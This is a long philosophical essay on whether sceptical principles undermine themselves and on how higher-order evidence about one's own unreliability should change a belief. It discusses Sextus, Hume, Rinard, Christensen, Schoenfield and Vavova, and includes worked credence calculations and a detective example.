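If we ought to doubt the sceptical principle, it may seem that we can go back to believing whatever we believed before. Suppose that a person who accepted the principle would have a credence of 0.5 in each of her beliefs, and that without it she would have a credence of 0.99 in a particular one. If she is unsure about the principle, she can average the two figures, as the astronomer did when she allowed for a flaw in her argument. With a credence of *r* in the principle, her credence in the belief is

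0.5*r* + 0.99(1 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, she thinks the principle is as likely to be false as true, but the result is still only 0.745, well below 0.99. If *r* is 0.1, the result is 0.941, and her doubt is still about six times what it was.

| Credence in the sceptical principle | Clerk's total, otherwise 0.9 | A belief otherwise at 0.99 | Sun's composition, otherwise 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
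| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.745 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.941 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.896 | 0.985 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

A credence of 0.01 in the principle has the same effect as the uniform 1 per cent correction. To get back to 0.9999, the astronomer would have to reject the principle almost completely. Applying the principle to itself lowers her credence in it only to 0.5, so she needs a separate argument to justify rejecting it, such as the earlier one from Bayes's rule.

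The average treats the principle like any other uncertain claim. Some philosophers would object that a false principle about what we ought to believe gives us no reason to change our beliefs, however plausible we find it. On this view, the astronomer may keep her confidence of 0.9999 if the principle is false, whether or not she doubts it.

A sceptic can also apply the principle to his own confidence in it. Suppose that he would have a credence of 0.99 in the principle if he made no allowance for his fallibility. Applying the principle to itself at that strength lowers his credence to about 0.505. But now he only half accepts the principle, so he should mark the original 0.99 down by less, to 0.743. At that higher credence he has to mark it down by more, to 0.626, and then by less, to 0.683. The swings get smaller, and his credence settles at about 0.664. Any other belief that would have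 been at 0.99 settles there too. The sceptic has therefore lost some confidence in his scepticism, but his ordinary beliefs are still far weaker than they were.

### Hume and Price on doubting a doubt

Hume discusses people who reject sceptical arguments without examining them. They say that if the arguments are strong, then reason can produce strong arguments and so has some authority, and if the arguments are weak, they can't overturn reason's conclusions. Hume thinks this argument is mistaken. He pictures reason as a queen who issues laws from her throne. Her enemy has to shelter under her protection, and uses rational arguments to obtain "a patent under her hand and seal", an official document declaring her unfit to rule. The patent has exactly as much authority as the queen. As it weakens her authority it weakens its own, until neither has any left.

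The figures support Hume against those who quickly dismiss the sceptical argument, since it can do a lot of damage even after losing half its force. They don't support his claim that reason and the sceptical argument both lose all their authority. He reduces reason's authority because of the argument, but doesn't restore any of it as the argument itself weakens. A sceptic who recalculates in both directions ends up at 0.664, not zero.

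Richard Price, the friend who may have talked Hume out of his regress, claimed instead that doubting a doubt strengthens the belief. He and Hume seem to have different kinds of doubt in mind. When we lose confidence in a claim, we should usually lose confidence in whatever it supports and gain confidence in whatever it counts against. In Hume's regress, each new doubt concerns something that supports the belief, such as the supervisor's opinion that his estimates are accurate. Price's remark fits a doubt about something that counts against the belief. If the supervisor begins to suspect that the story about the clerk's sleepless night was invented, he should become more confident in the total. But his confidence should rise only to about where it was before he heard the story, and should get that far only if he stops believing the story altogether.

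### Doubting everything without believing that one should

In an answer on the website AskPhilosophers, Avnur (2015) separates people who doubt everything from people who believe the theory that everyone should doubt everything. Someone who doubts everything also doubts whether he should be doubting. This isn't a contradiction, and it can happen to anyone who has no idea what to think about some issue. Someone who believes the theory is in an unstable position, because she believes something she thinks she ought to doubt.

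Avnur adds that most sceptical theories philosophers now discuss concern a single subject, such as morality or the external world, and so don't apply to themselves. The theory that we should doubt all moral beliefs isn't a moral belief, at least if "should" refers to good thinking, not good conduct. Ordinary doubts don't apply to themselves either, for the same reason. The supervisor who doubts the clerk's addition needn't doubt his own doubt, because he didn't arrive at it by adding up the clerk's column.

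Even universal scepticism is hard to reduce to a contradiction. A sceptic may hold that suspending judgement is the only justified attitude to any claim, including this one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that is consistent unless we add the principle that anyone committed to a claim is also committed to thinking that belief in it is justified. The sceptic can suspend judgement about that principle too. He then avoids contradiction, but he gives nobody else a reason to accept his view.

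### Sextus and the purgative

Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE, wrote the fullest surviving account of Pyrrhonian scepticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) describes the Pyrrhonist as skilled at finding, for every argument, an equally good argument on the other side. Interpreters disagree about whether the Pyrrhonist has no beliefs at all or only lacks beliefs about philosophical, scientific and theoretical matters.

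Sextus Empiricus denies that a universal sceptic must hold even the view that nothing is settled. In his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, which Mary Mills Patrick translated in *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*, he says that "I determine nothing" is not a doctrine but a report of the speaker's present feeling. "Every thing is incomprehensible" is short for something like "I have not yet understood any of the disputed things that I have looked into". He distinguishes himself from the later members of Plato's Academy, who firmly asserted that nothing can be understood, by allowing that some things may be. He also says that the sceptic's phrases can refute themselves, "just as cathartic medicines not only purge the body of humors" but also carry themselves off.

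Myles Burnyeat doubted that reports of this kind can replace beliefs. In *Can the Sceptic Live His Scepticism?* (1980) he pointed out that a stick can look bent to someone who is sure it is straight, so we can have a sensory appearance without believing it. But if I weigh the arguments on both sides and they appear equally strong to me, it is hard to see how this differs from believing that they are equally strong.

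Sextus faces the charge of self-refutation most directly at the end of *Against the Logicians*, after a long series of arguments that there are no proofs. His opponents, whom he calls dogmatists because they hold doctrines, ask whether the case against proof is itself a proof (Sienkiewicz 2022, *Proof against Proof*). If it isn't, they argue, nobody need accept it, and if it is, there is at least one proof.

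Suppose first that the argument against proof isn't itself a proof. Then, Sextus replies, it fails to show that there are no proofs, but its failure doesn't show that there are any. A bad argument for a claim doesn't show that the claim is false, even if it's the only argument we have considered. So we should suspend judgement about whether there are proofs. Sextus also says that sceptics find the case against proof merely persuasive for the moment, and don't know whether it will persuade them later.

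Now suppose that the argument against proof is itself a proof. Proofs have true conclusions, so there are no proofs, and the dogmatists have done as much to abolish proof as to establish it. They object that the argument then rules itself out along with all the others. Sextus first suggests that it may be an exception. People call Zeus the father of gods and men without meaning that he is his own father, and likewise there may be no proofs except the proof that there are no others. He then says that it doesn't matter if the argument rules itself out. He compares it to fire, which consumes itself after consuming the wood, to a purgative, which leaves the body with the fluids it drives out, and to a ladder that a person can kick away after climbing it.

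Scholars disagree about how much Sextus concedes here. Burnyeat distinguished the *statement* that there is no proof, which the dogmatists try to turn against the person who makes it, from the *argument* for it, which eliminates itself. Castagnoli builds on a similar distinction between self-refutation, which commits the speaker to the opposite claim (here, that proof exists), and self-elimination, which commits him to nothing. Castagnoli holds that Sextus accepts only self-elimination and uses it to answer the charge of self-refutation. Mark McPherran thinks that Sextus embraces self-refutation, and that the sceptic first believes the argument and then sees that it has refuted itself. Renata Ziemińska complains that even self-elimination is an evasion that ends rational discussion. Sienkiewicz replies that the argument loses only its status as a proof, so the sceptic can still offer it as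 a weaker kind of reason.

The Zeus answer won't help someone who doubts every belief because people are fallible, since that reason applies equally to his own principle. The purgative answer is better, but it creates a difficulty. A recovered patient no longer needs the medicine, but a sceptic who is still in doubt after getting rid of his argument can no longer give a reason for his doubt.

### Reasoning a sceptic out of scepticism

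In *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, Rinard uses this difficulty to try to persuade convinced sceptics to give up their view. Timothy Williamson had written that philosophical treatments of scepticism are "better at prevention than at cure". Rinard offers a cure using only premises that a sceptic about the external world could accept.

This sceptic thinks that our evidence about the world consists of how things appear, and that things would appear the same to a brain in a vat. Rinard imagines a vat whose makers can afford to keep the brain alive for only one minute, so they give it false memories of a normal life. Apparent memories would be the same in this vat as in an ordinary life, so the sceptic has to doubt the past as well as the external world.

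Scepticism about the past also affects long arguments. By the time someone reaches the end of one, she no longer has every step in mind and only seems to remember having gone through them. Rinard describes Candace, who works carefully through a complex argument and then learns that she has taken a drug that often produces false memories. Candace should now suspend judgement about the conclusion, even if her reasoning was perfect. A sceptic about the past has to treat all his long arguments this way, so he has to conclude that nobody is justified in believing anything on the basis of a long argument. But he reached this conclusion by a long argument, so he now believes something that he also believes he shouldn't believe, which Rinard considers irrational. She compares him to Randall, who decides that his evidence doesn't entitle him to believe that the stock market will return 8 per cent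 a year, but goes on believing it and invests all his savings.

The sceptic might retreat to suspending judgement about whether anyone knows anything about the external world. Rinard answers that he will then have to suspend judgement about long arguments too, including the one that led him there. If he also suspends judgement about whether he ought to be suspending it, he can no longer see any reason for his position. When he sees his own hands and feels inclined to believe in them, he has no reason to resist. Rinard holds that there is always some rational attitude to a question. Since she has ruled out both believing scepticism and suspending judgement about it, she concludes that the sceptic should believe it is false.

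Sextus might not have minded this description. He says sceptics assent to things that affect their feelings and compel their assent, so he could look at his hands, go along with the appearance and feel no need for an argument against it. Rinard's case is stronger against someone who believes in scepticism because of an argument, and she says she addresses only such sceptics.

Rinard's argument also depends on how much a person can keep in mind at once. Someone with a far larger working memory might hold the whole sceptical argument in mind and accept it without undermining herself. It is uncomfortable to reject a view that a cleverer version of oneself would hold. Rinard replies that we can't simply copy such a person's beliefs. She would correctly believe that a cleverer version of us exists, but we shouldn't believe that. This is a fair point about copying beliefs, but it doesn't show that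 the cleverer person would be wrong about scepticism. Rinard doesn't try to say which of the sceptic's premises is false, and her argument seems to establish what people with our limits can coherently believe rather than whether the sceptic is right.

### Is the sceptic's argument idle?

Crispin Wright's *Scepticism and Dreaming: Imploding the Demon* (1991) makes the collapse more immediate. Wright starts from Descartes's worry that he might be dreaming. Dreamers see things that aren't there and also reason badly, without noticing. If a person can't trust her senses until she has ruled out that she is dreaming, she can't trust her reasoning until then either, including any that persuaded her of scepticism. Rinard objects that Wright sets up the sceptic's argument in an unusual way and that his criticism misses the more common version. It might, since a brain in a vat could have only misleading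 experiences and still reason perfectly well. Human fallibility is more like dreaming, because people make mistakes in arguments as well as in what they see. Wright's point therefore applies better to a sceptic who appeals to fallibility than to one who appeals to the vat.

Dixon (2022), in *The insignificance of philosophical skepticism*, poses a dilemma for the common version of the vat argument. In that version, I can know that I have hands only if I also know that I am not a handless brain in a vat. But nothing lets me know that I am not such a brain, so I don't know that I have hands. The argument relies on a closure principle, on which anyone who knows one thing and competently deduces another from it can also know the second.

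Dixon argues that I don't know the sceptic's conclusion, which is that I don't know I have hands. If I knew it, I could deduce that I fail to meet the conditions for knowing I have hands, whatever they are. But Dixon imagines people whose brains are incompatible with the simulation, so that if they were in a vat, every object would have "BIV Simulated Object" written on it in big red letters. When such a person sees her hands without a label, she can tell that they are real, even though her experience is just like mine. If my experience can't show me that I am not a brain in a vat, it can't show me that I am not one of these people either. So I don't know that I fail to meet the conditions for knowing I have hands, and by closure I don't know the sceptic's conclusion.

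Yet if the sceptic's argument is sound and I know its premises, I can know its conclusion by deducing it. The sceptic has to accept a contradiction or admit that I don't know the premises. Dixon says that admitting this makes her argument idle. She might reply that a person can have good reason to believe the premises without knowing them. Dixon answers that a deductive argument that could never put anybody in a position to know its conclusion doesn't give anybody adequate justification for it either.

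The step about the lucky people looks vulnerable. Experience can't show me that I am not one of them, but the sceptic's argument, if sound, is itself a reason to think that I am not. Dixon says that the sceptic would beg the question by using her conclusion this way, because she would be relying on it to defend one of her own premises. But the premise at issue, that I don't know that I fail to meet the conditions for knowledge, belongs to Dixon's argument, not the sceptic's.

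### Rules about disagreement

Philosophers who study disagreement have met the same problem with a much milder rule. Many of them think that when equally capable and well-informed people disagree with someone, she should move towards their opinion, and that she shouldn't rely on the disputed reasoning to judge how capable they are. But equally capable philosophers disagree about this rule. If a supporter has a credence of 0.8 in it and her opponents have 0.2, following the rule by giving both sides equal weight lowers her credence in it to 0.5.

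Adam Elga had defended a rule of this kind, but in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010) he concluded that it must make an exception for disputes about itself. He compares a rule without this exception to a consumer magazine that recommends one toaster but also recommends following a rival magazine, which recommends a different one. No reader can follow all this advice. Elga argues that any basic rule for forming beliefs must exempt itself to avoid such conflicts, so exempting this rule isn't special pleading.

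David Christensen replies that a rule can be correct even if people who follow it should sometimes doubt it. He considers a very modest rule. If I have thought casually about a question for ten minutes, and then learn that many cleverer and better-informed people have thought about it for a long time and have independently and unanimously reached the opposite answer, I should stop believing mine. Suppose I approve of this rule after ten minutes' thought, and then learn that all the experts reject it. According to the rule, I should stop believing it. That doesn't show that the rule is wrong, and it would be strange to make an exception so that I could go on believing it after ten minutes' thought. Christensen accepts that, as a result, I may be unable to satisfy every ideal of rational thinking at once, which is the sort of dilemma that Rinard thinks impossible.

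Christensen's reply seems right about the modest rule, and it confirms that the sceptical principle could be true even though it undermines itself. But the rules about disagreement undermine themselves only while the disagreement lasts. If the experts changed their minds, I could believe the modest rule without violating it. Someone who doubts every belief because people are fallible could never believe the sceptical principle in this way, because neither agreement nor further inquiry will make people infallible.

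### A sceptic who borrows his premises

Some sceptics say that none of this concerns them, because they don't believe the sceptical principle. They only point out that their opponents believe it, or believe things that lead to it, and so ought to be in doubt by their own standards. Sextus often argues this way.

Objections about what a sceptic can rationally believe, such as Avnur's and Rinard's, don't apply to a person like this, but Wright's and Dixon's may apply to the people he is trying to persuade. Dixon says that an argument for scepticism has to support its conclusion whoever puts it forward, and even if nobody does. If the astronomer gives up her belief about the Sun because of the sceptical principle, she has to rely on the principle herself, even if the man who reminded her of it doesn't. Once she doubts the principle as much as everything else, she has lost most of her reason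 for giving up the belief.

The sceptic can still say that the astronomer's beliefs don't fit together, and Dixon concedes that an argument with this more limited aim may succeed. But the astronomer can then give up the sceptical principle and keep her other beliefs, whereas if she keeps the principle, she has to doubt them and the principle as well. The sceptic can't object if she gives it up, since he doesn't believe it either.

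She may never have believed that fallibility alone is a sufficient reason to doubt any belief, however well tested. When she set aside 1 per cent for a flaw in her argument, she accepted only that she was fallible, and worked out roughly how much that mattered. A sceptic who wants to use only her premises has to start from something she does accept, such as the view that she should lose confidence when she has evidence that she, in particular, has judged badly.

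## When does evidence about our own unreliability count against a belief?

The astronomer has no reason to lower her confidence just because human beings make mistakes. But she might have a very good reason if she learns that she herself makes a particular kind of mistake in conditions like today's. Philosophers call such information higher-order evidence, which bears on how well somebody has judged the first-order evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on whether a claim is true, as the Sun's spectrum bears on what the Sun is made of.

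In *Deferring to Doubt* (2022), Miriam Schoenfield adapts a case from Sophie Horowitz. A police detective is investigating a jewel theft with two suspects. Before looking at any evidence, she has a credence of 0.5 that each is the thief. After a night of cracking codes and studying photographs, she concludes that Lucy did it. She is right, and she has reasoned correctly. She rings her partner, Alex, who points out that she is always very confident after working all night, and that her late-night conclusions are no more accurate than chance. The detective has good reason to trust Alex about this.

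Many philosophers think she should go back to 0.5, although that means giving up a true belief that she has good evidence for. It is surprisingly hard to explain why she should.

### "Lucky me"

The detective could reply that she is often wrong when tired, but not always, so what matters is whether she was right tonight, which she was if Lucy is the thief. She could then go over the fingerprints and the other evidence again, find that it still points to Lucy, and conclude that she was probably right despite being tired. Schoenfield calls this the "lucky me" response.

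Something seems wrong with this reply, since the detective could have given it on all the nights when she blamed the wrong person. Philosophers usually rule it out with an independence principle. In the rough version Christensen (2018) gives in *On Acting as Judge in One's Own (Epistemic) Case*, a person who gets evidence about her own thinking should respond according to how reliable that thinking is, and she must assess its reliability without relying on it. His example is a hospital doctor who has been awake for 27 hours and has just worked out a dose. It would be irrational for the doctor to conclude that tiredness hasn't affected him on the grounds that the patient's chart supports that dose, even if it does.

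Under such a principle, the detective must set aside the night's reasoning when she judges how far to trust it. That leaves her with two suspects and a record of picking the right one half the time, so her confidence in her conclusion should be 0.5.

Stated like this, the principle sounds odd. It implies that a detective trying to find the thief should set aside the fingerprints because she is tired, even though the fingerprints bear on who took the jewels and her tiredness doesn't.

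### Why ordinary updating seems to fall short

People who defend independence principles answer that updating by Bayes's rule won't get the detective to 0.5. It works for Alex, who hasn't seen the evidence. Whether or not Lucy is the thief, there is a 50 per cent chance that the detective names her after a sleepless night, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and Alex stays at 0.5. The supervisor was in a similar position when he heard that the clerk had been up all night, because he hadn't added the column himself.

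Suppose the evidence the detective has seen supports Lucy's guilt at 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. The detective then learns how her late-night conclusions have turned out in the past. That record is equally probable whether Lucy is guilty or innocent, so the likelihood ratio is again 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1. Schoenfield holds that ordinary updating might lower the detective's confidence a little, but can't lower it all the way to 0.5. She defends this claim in a separate manuscript, and warns that it is crucial to her paper and far from obvious.

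Two cases from Christensen give it some support. In the first, a student taking a multiple-choice test knows that the right answers are spread at random over five letters. Before she reads question 8, her credence in answer C, which is 15, is 0.2. Then she sees that the question asks for 2.5 × (9 − 3), works it out, and becomes extremely confident in C, and the statistic about the letters hardly matters any more.

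In the other case, the test has no letters, and she writes down 15. She then learns that someone gave her a drug that makes people get four out of five such sums wrong while feeling clear-headed. She has had the drug before and got only 20 per cent of her answers right. Christensen thinks that her credence in 15 should fall to about 0.2. In both cases she has a statistic that supports 0.2 and a question whose only possible answer is 15, but she should follow the arithmetic in the first case and the statistic in the second. He suggests that an independence principle explains the difference, because it prevents her from relying fully on arithmetic she has reason to distrust. Standard probability theory can't easily explain the difference, since it describes a reasoner who never gets a sum wrong.

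### Treating oneself as an instrument

If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, its owner can subtract two degrees and go on using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a rule, due to Sherrilyn Roush, for treating one's own confidence in much the same way. It starts from a person's calibration curve, which gives the objective probability that a claim is true when she has a certain credence in it. If P is her credence and PR the objective probability, the curve says that PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *x*) = *y*. The rule is that once she learns this, she should change her credence from *x* to *y*:

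P_new(*q*) = P_old(*q* | P_old(*q*) = *x* and PR(*q* | P_old(*q*) = *x*) = *y*) = *y*

Suppose a witness saw a murder at close range and is 95 per cent sure that the killer is the third man in a line-up. She then learns that witnesses that confident in such conditions are right only 70 per cent of the time. Under the rule, her credence drops to 0.7. The detective's credence drops from 0.95 to 0.5, as the defenders of independence want. Someone who learns that she is usually underconfident should become more confident.

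The rule follows from three assumptions. A person's credences must obey the laws of probability and match what she takes the objective probabilities to be, and she must update them in the ordinary way. This seems to contradict Schoenfield, who says ordinary updating can't bring the detective's credence to 0.5.

The explanation probably lies in the assumption about objective probabilities, which has well-known exceptions. Someone who knows that a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 that it landed heads, unless she has seen it land. If the detective still trusts her reading of the fingerprints, she is rather like someone who has seen the coin land. A defender of the rule can say that she already used the fingerprints to arrive at 0.95 and shouldn't use them again to resist the correction. This reply is reasonable, but it amounts to an independence principle.

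People who accept that we should correct for our reliability also disagree about what the correction applies to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz. Anton and Ana study the same evidence. Anton correctly concludes that it supports a claim, and Ana wrongly concludes that it supports the opposite. Both then learn that people in their condition are right only 60 per cent of the time. If each should be 60 per cent confident in their own conclusion, Anton gets no credit for having reasoned well. Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose that a person should be 60 per cent confident in whatever the evidence really supports. This gives Anton credit, but Ana can't follow the advice, because nothing she has learned would show her that she is wrong about what the evidence supports. The dispute doesn't affect the detective, since both proposals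 give the same answer at 50 per cent.

### Why not doubt that the sun will rise?

Schoenfield describes doubting a belief as an inquiry in which a person sets aside some of what she normally relies on and asks whether she can reason her way back to the belief from what is left. For example, a man walking to work hears a story about a house fire and wonders whether he left the stove on. He sets aside his belief that it is off, but he remembers cleaning it just before he left and would have noticed a flame, so he concludes again that it is off. But when the detective sets aside the reasoning she did during the night, she can't get back to her belief about Lucy.

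Someone who sets aside induction can't recover the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. Almost everyone who notices this keeps the belief anyway. So we need a reason why the detective should give up her belief when she can't recover it, while the rest of us may keep ours about the sunrise.

A few philosophers don't need a way to distinguish the detective's case from our belief about the sunrise. Some think the detective should stay confident, and sceptics think we should give up the belief about the sunrise as well. Others think we can reason our way out of any sceptical doubt, as Rinard tries to show for doubts about the external world.

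Schoenfield earlier suggested that the difference lies in how definite the remaining credence is, but now thinks that this doesn't solve the problem. When the detective sets aside her reasoning, she is left with a credence of exactly 0.5, so she expects to be less accurate if she changes it. Someone who sets aside induction may have no idea how likely the sunrise is. If her attitude covers the whole range from 0 to 1, she doesn't expect to become less accurate by changing it, and becoming confident again wouldn't be a mistake from her own point of view. But some sceptics say that a person with no reason to favour either of two possibilities should give each of them 0.5, and such a sceptic also ends up with exactly 0.5 for the sunrise.

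### Reason to think we are wrong

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) starts from cases in which people learn what has shaped their beliefs. One is that of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between statements true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on the world, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. His choice of university seemed to explain why he accepted the distinction, though it had no bearing on whether the distinction was sound.

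Every belief has some influence of this kind behind it, so we can't give up all such beliefs without becoming general sceptics. Vavova therefore distinguishes two principles:

- The Good Independent Reason Principle: to the extent that a person has good independent reason to think she is mistaken about something, she must revise her confidence accordingly, as far as she can.
- The No Independent Reason Principle: to the extent that a person lacks good independent reason to think she is *not* mistaken about such matters, she must revise her confidence accordingly, as far as she can.

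A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence for it. Vavova accepts the Good Independent Reason Principle and rejects the other principle.

She illustrates the difference with an experiment. A woman watches a video, then reads data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients. She finds the data overwhelming and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then write to say that half the participants saw a video with hidden cues favouring one reading of the data, and that all of those participants adopted that reading. They won't tell her which video she saw. She can't sensibly reply that the data really were overwhelming and that, luckily, she must have seen the harmless video. But an experimenter who merely reflects that someone might once have shown hidden cues to her can dismiss the thought, because she has no evidence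 that anyone did.

The participant has learned that her error is fairly probable, not merely possible. Suppose the data support a credence of 0.9 for someone who reads them properly, and someone who saw the hidden cues should fall back to 0.5. If there is an even chance that the participant saw the cues, her credence should be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.7. It should be 0.62 if 70 per cent of the participants saw the cues, and 0.78 if 30 per cent did.

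Even a very strange possibility can become a good reason for doubt if we get new evidence for it. Vavova imagines a friend who remarks that we might be brains in vats, which gives us no new information. But if the friend confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put us in a vat, we have much more reason to worry.

Vavova argues that if we set aside induction, we have nothing left with which to judge whether it is reliable. We then have no independent reason to think it unreliable, so the Good Independent Reason Principle doesn't require us to revise our belief that the sun will rise. Under the No Independent Reason Principle, we would have to give up that belief. Vavova denies that her choice of principle is merely convenient. She argues that information counts as evidence only against a background of beliefs we take for granted, and someone who sets everything aside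 has no such background. She doesn't claim to have refuted the sceptic about induction. Her principle applies to local errors, which we can assess from outside, and has no bearing on whether we are wrong about everything.

On Vavova's proposal, whether Cohen should lose confidence depends on what he knows about the two universities. If he knows only that they are equally good at training philosophers, he should, because his belief matches the place he went to and one of the two groups must be wrong. If he had independent evidence that Harvard's professors were far more charismatic and that students there tended to adopt their teachers' views, he might reasonably think he was lucky not to have gone there. Vavova's sceptic would need evidence that bias has probably shaped a belief, while Hannon's needs only a reasonable possibility that it has.

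### Facts about how we reasoned

Independence principles would be much too strong if they prevented a person from mentioning her own reasoning at all. Suppose two friends do the same simple addition. One gets 17 and checks it several times on paper and with a calculator, and the other then says the answer is 13. The first friend should probably stay confident in 17, even though she had no earlier reason to think the other was worse at sums.

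Christensen says that she can do so without assuming that 17 is correct. Two sober people who sincerely check an easy sum with a calculator almost never disagree, so when two people do disagree, one of them is very likely joking, careless or mentally impaired. She knows that she has been careful and isn't joking, and she doesn't feel confused. These facts about her reasoning make it probable that she is right, whatever the sum was. She could have worked this out before she saw the numbers.

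He tests the idea with exam questions that include a decoy, a wrong answer that looks right at first. A student thinks she has spotted the decoy, then hears that her equally able friend has chosen it. She can reasonably stay confident, because people who think they have spotted a decoy are usually right. Suppose instead that half the questions contain a double decoy, a right answer that looks like a trap, and that her friend has been right in half of these disagreements. She should now lose confidence, even though her mathematical reasons for rejecting the supposed decoy are the same. This suggests that her confidence in the first case was justified by her record in such cases, not by the mathematics alone.

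The astronomer can also use facts of this kind, such as the agreement between different methods and rival groups, without assuming that those methods and groups are right. So when the doubts are ordinary, a well-tested belief can pass even the No Independent Reason Principle, because its tests supply an independent reason to think it is right. She can't answer doubts about induction this way, because she relies on induction when she treats past agreement as a sign of truth.

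Christensen doesn't think there is a sharp line between having evidence against one's own reliability and having none, and he would like one account to cover the whole range. The most promising idea he can find is that a person is entitled to some trust in herself without any evidence, and that evidence about her reliability would then raise or lower that trust. This would explain why nobody needs to prove that induction works before using it, though he offers the idea only as a direction for further work. He is convinced that we need an independence principle but admits that he can't yet formulate one precisely.

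### Schoenfield's dilemma

Schoenfield doubts that any distinction like Vavova's could guide a person deciding whether to give up a belief. She imagines the detective just after the phone call, wondering whether to go back to 0.5 and interested only in the truth.

1. Either the detective is still willing to use her reasoning about the fingerprints and photographs, or she isn't.
2. If she is, she has strong evidence that Lucy is the thief. She also has good reason to think that tonight was one of the nights when she got it right. To go back to 0.5 would look to her like deferring to somebody who knows less than she does.
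3. If she isn't, she has already set the reasoning aside. All she has left is two suspects and a poor record, so 0.5 simply looks correct to her.
4. In neither position does it matter to her *why* someone who set the reasoning aside would arrive at 0.5.

Vavova asks whether someone who sets aside the disputed reasoning has a positive reason to think she is mistaken, as the detective does, or merely has no reason to think she is right, like someone who has set aside induction. But a detective who still uses her reasoning doesn't care what she would think without it. If she has set it aside and her credence is 0.5, she would think that credence was right whether it came from a lack of information or a record of failure.

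Schoenfield says that a person cannot decide from a neutral position, before making up her mind whether to use the reasoning, because she either allows herself a certain step or doesn't. It may sometimes be unclear which she is doing, but then it is equally unclear what she should believe, and this gives her no reason to choose one way over the other.

Perhaps Vavova's principle could instead help someone who has set aside induction regain her belief. Schoenfield replies that the principle would then have to let us believe something when we have no reasons for or against it. Nobody should accept such a principle. If an urn contains black and white marbles in unknown proportions, we aren't entitled to believe the next one will be black just because we have no evidence that it will be white.

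She concludes that deliberation aimed at truth can't settle whether to give way to a doubt. On her view, a person who receives higher-order evidence may give up her belief or keep it, and even scepticism is optional. She thinks that what people actually do depends partly on how much they had to set aside before they could no longer recover the belief. Most people have learned to live with being unable to justify induction from scratch. It bothers them much more if setting aside something as small as one night's work leaves a belief without support.

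Schoenfield concedes that something like Vavova's principle may still be true of rationality, but she objects that truth-seekers can't see why they should follow it. She thinks rationality matters because truth does, so she regards a principle with this defect as suspect, though she grants that others may disagree.

### Deciding before the night begins

Schoenfield's argument is persuasive about the moment after the phone call. But the detective could have considered the question earlier in the evening, before she had any reasoning to defend, and compared several policies for the nights when she works late. One common way to score a credence is to square its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. If she is always 95 per cent confident by morning, her average scores are as follows.

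| Share of late-night conclusions that are right | Stay at 0.95 | Go back to 0.5 | Match confidence to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4525 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.2725 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.0475 |

With her actual record, she does much better by going back to 0.5. Believing whatever the evidence really supports would be better still, but she can't carry out that plan, because on half of these nights she will be sure she has done so and be wrong.

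The planner can't find a similar case against induction. To show that people do better when they ignore the past, she would need a record of how induction has performed, and she would have to assume that this record was a guide to the future. So she has a reason to distrust her late-night conclusions but no reason to distrust induction, as Vavova wanted.

Schoenfield comes close to this with the example of programming a robot to explore Mars. If the programmer thinks the robot will do no better than chance at certain calculations when its battery is low, she will want it to abandon those calculations whenever it detects a low battery. She won't want it to abandon everything it knows about Earth merely because it could set that knowledge aside and fail to recover it. Schoenfield suggests that evolution may have made people sensitive to some errors and not others for similar reasons. She warns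 that this explanation doesn't help against the sceptic, because it assumes an external world with a regular past.

The same is true of the detective's planning, which can't persuade anyone who doubts induction. But the question was why people who trust induction should distrust themselves after a sleepless night, and they are entitled to use induction to answer it.

By morning the detective has evidence that she lacked the evening before, and it seems to her that tonight is an exception. A plan made in the evening still doesn't show her that she is wrong about this. She would have to stick to the plan even though her own evidence seems to count against it, much as someone who has promised to hand over his car keys after drinking must do so even if he feels fine. But she can instead go to bed and read the file again the next day, when Alex's statistics about late nights will no longer apply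 to her.

### Keeping the belief

Some philosophers accept the conclusion that the others are trying to avoid. On the steadfast view, the detective shouldn't go back to 0.5, because her evidence still supports Lucy's guilt as it did before Alex spoke.

Michael Titelbaum defends one version of this view, known as the right-reason view. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, explains that on this view any mistake about what rationality requires is itself irrational. If the detective has reasoned correctly, she should therefore reject the suggestion that she hasn't, however reliable its source. But a detective who has reasoned badly feels just as sure, so she can't tell that this advice doesn't apply to her.

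Maria Lasonen-Aarnio has argued that it is very hard to state a general rule by which evidence of our own irrationality always weakens a belief. A person who receives such evidence is supposed to respond rationally to learning that she hasn't responded rationally, so the rules of rationality can conflict. General rules for settling the conflict run into paradoxes, much as rules about disagreement do when people disagree about them. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, a belief may stay justified even if the person who holds it has misleading evidence that it isn't.

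Suppose a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel to reach an airport fifty miles beyond her planned destination. She then sees that she is at 10,500 feet, where a shortage of oxygen can impair people's judgement without their noticing. On Lasonen-Aarnio's view, she might be justified in believing both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence doesn't support this. Philosophers call this awkward combination epistemic akrasia, after the Greek word for acting against one's better judgement. Horowitz objects that the pilot could explain being right only as luck. If she reasoned this way on every flight, she could count up the times she believed she had been right and conclude that thin air doesn't affect her.

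Vavova objects to the steadfast view with a simpler example. If I learn that somebody hypnotised me into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, I should doubt that belief just as I would if I read in an atlas that the capital is Augusta. Ignoring the news about hypnosis would be absurd, even though it isn't about Maine.

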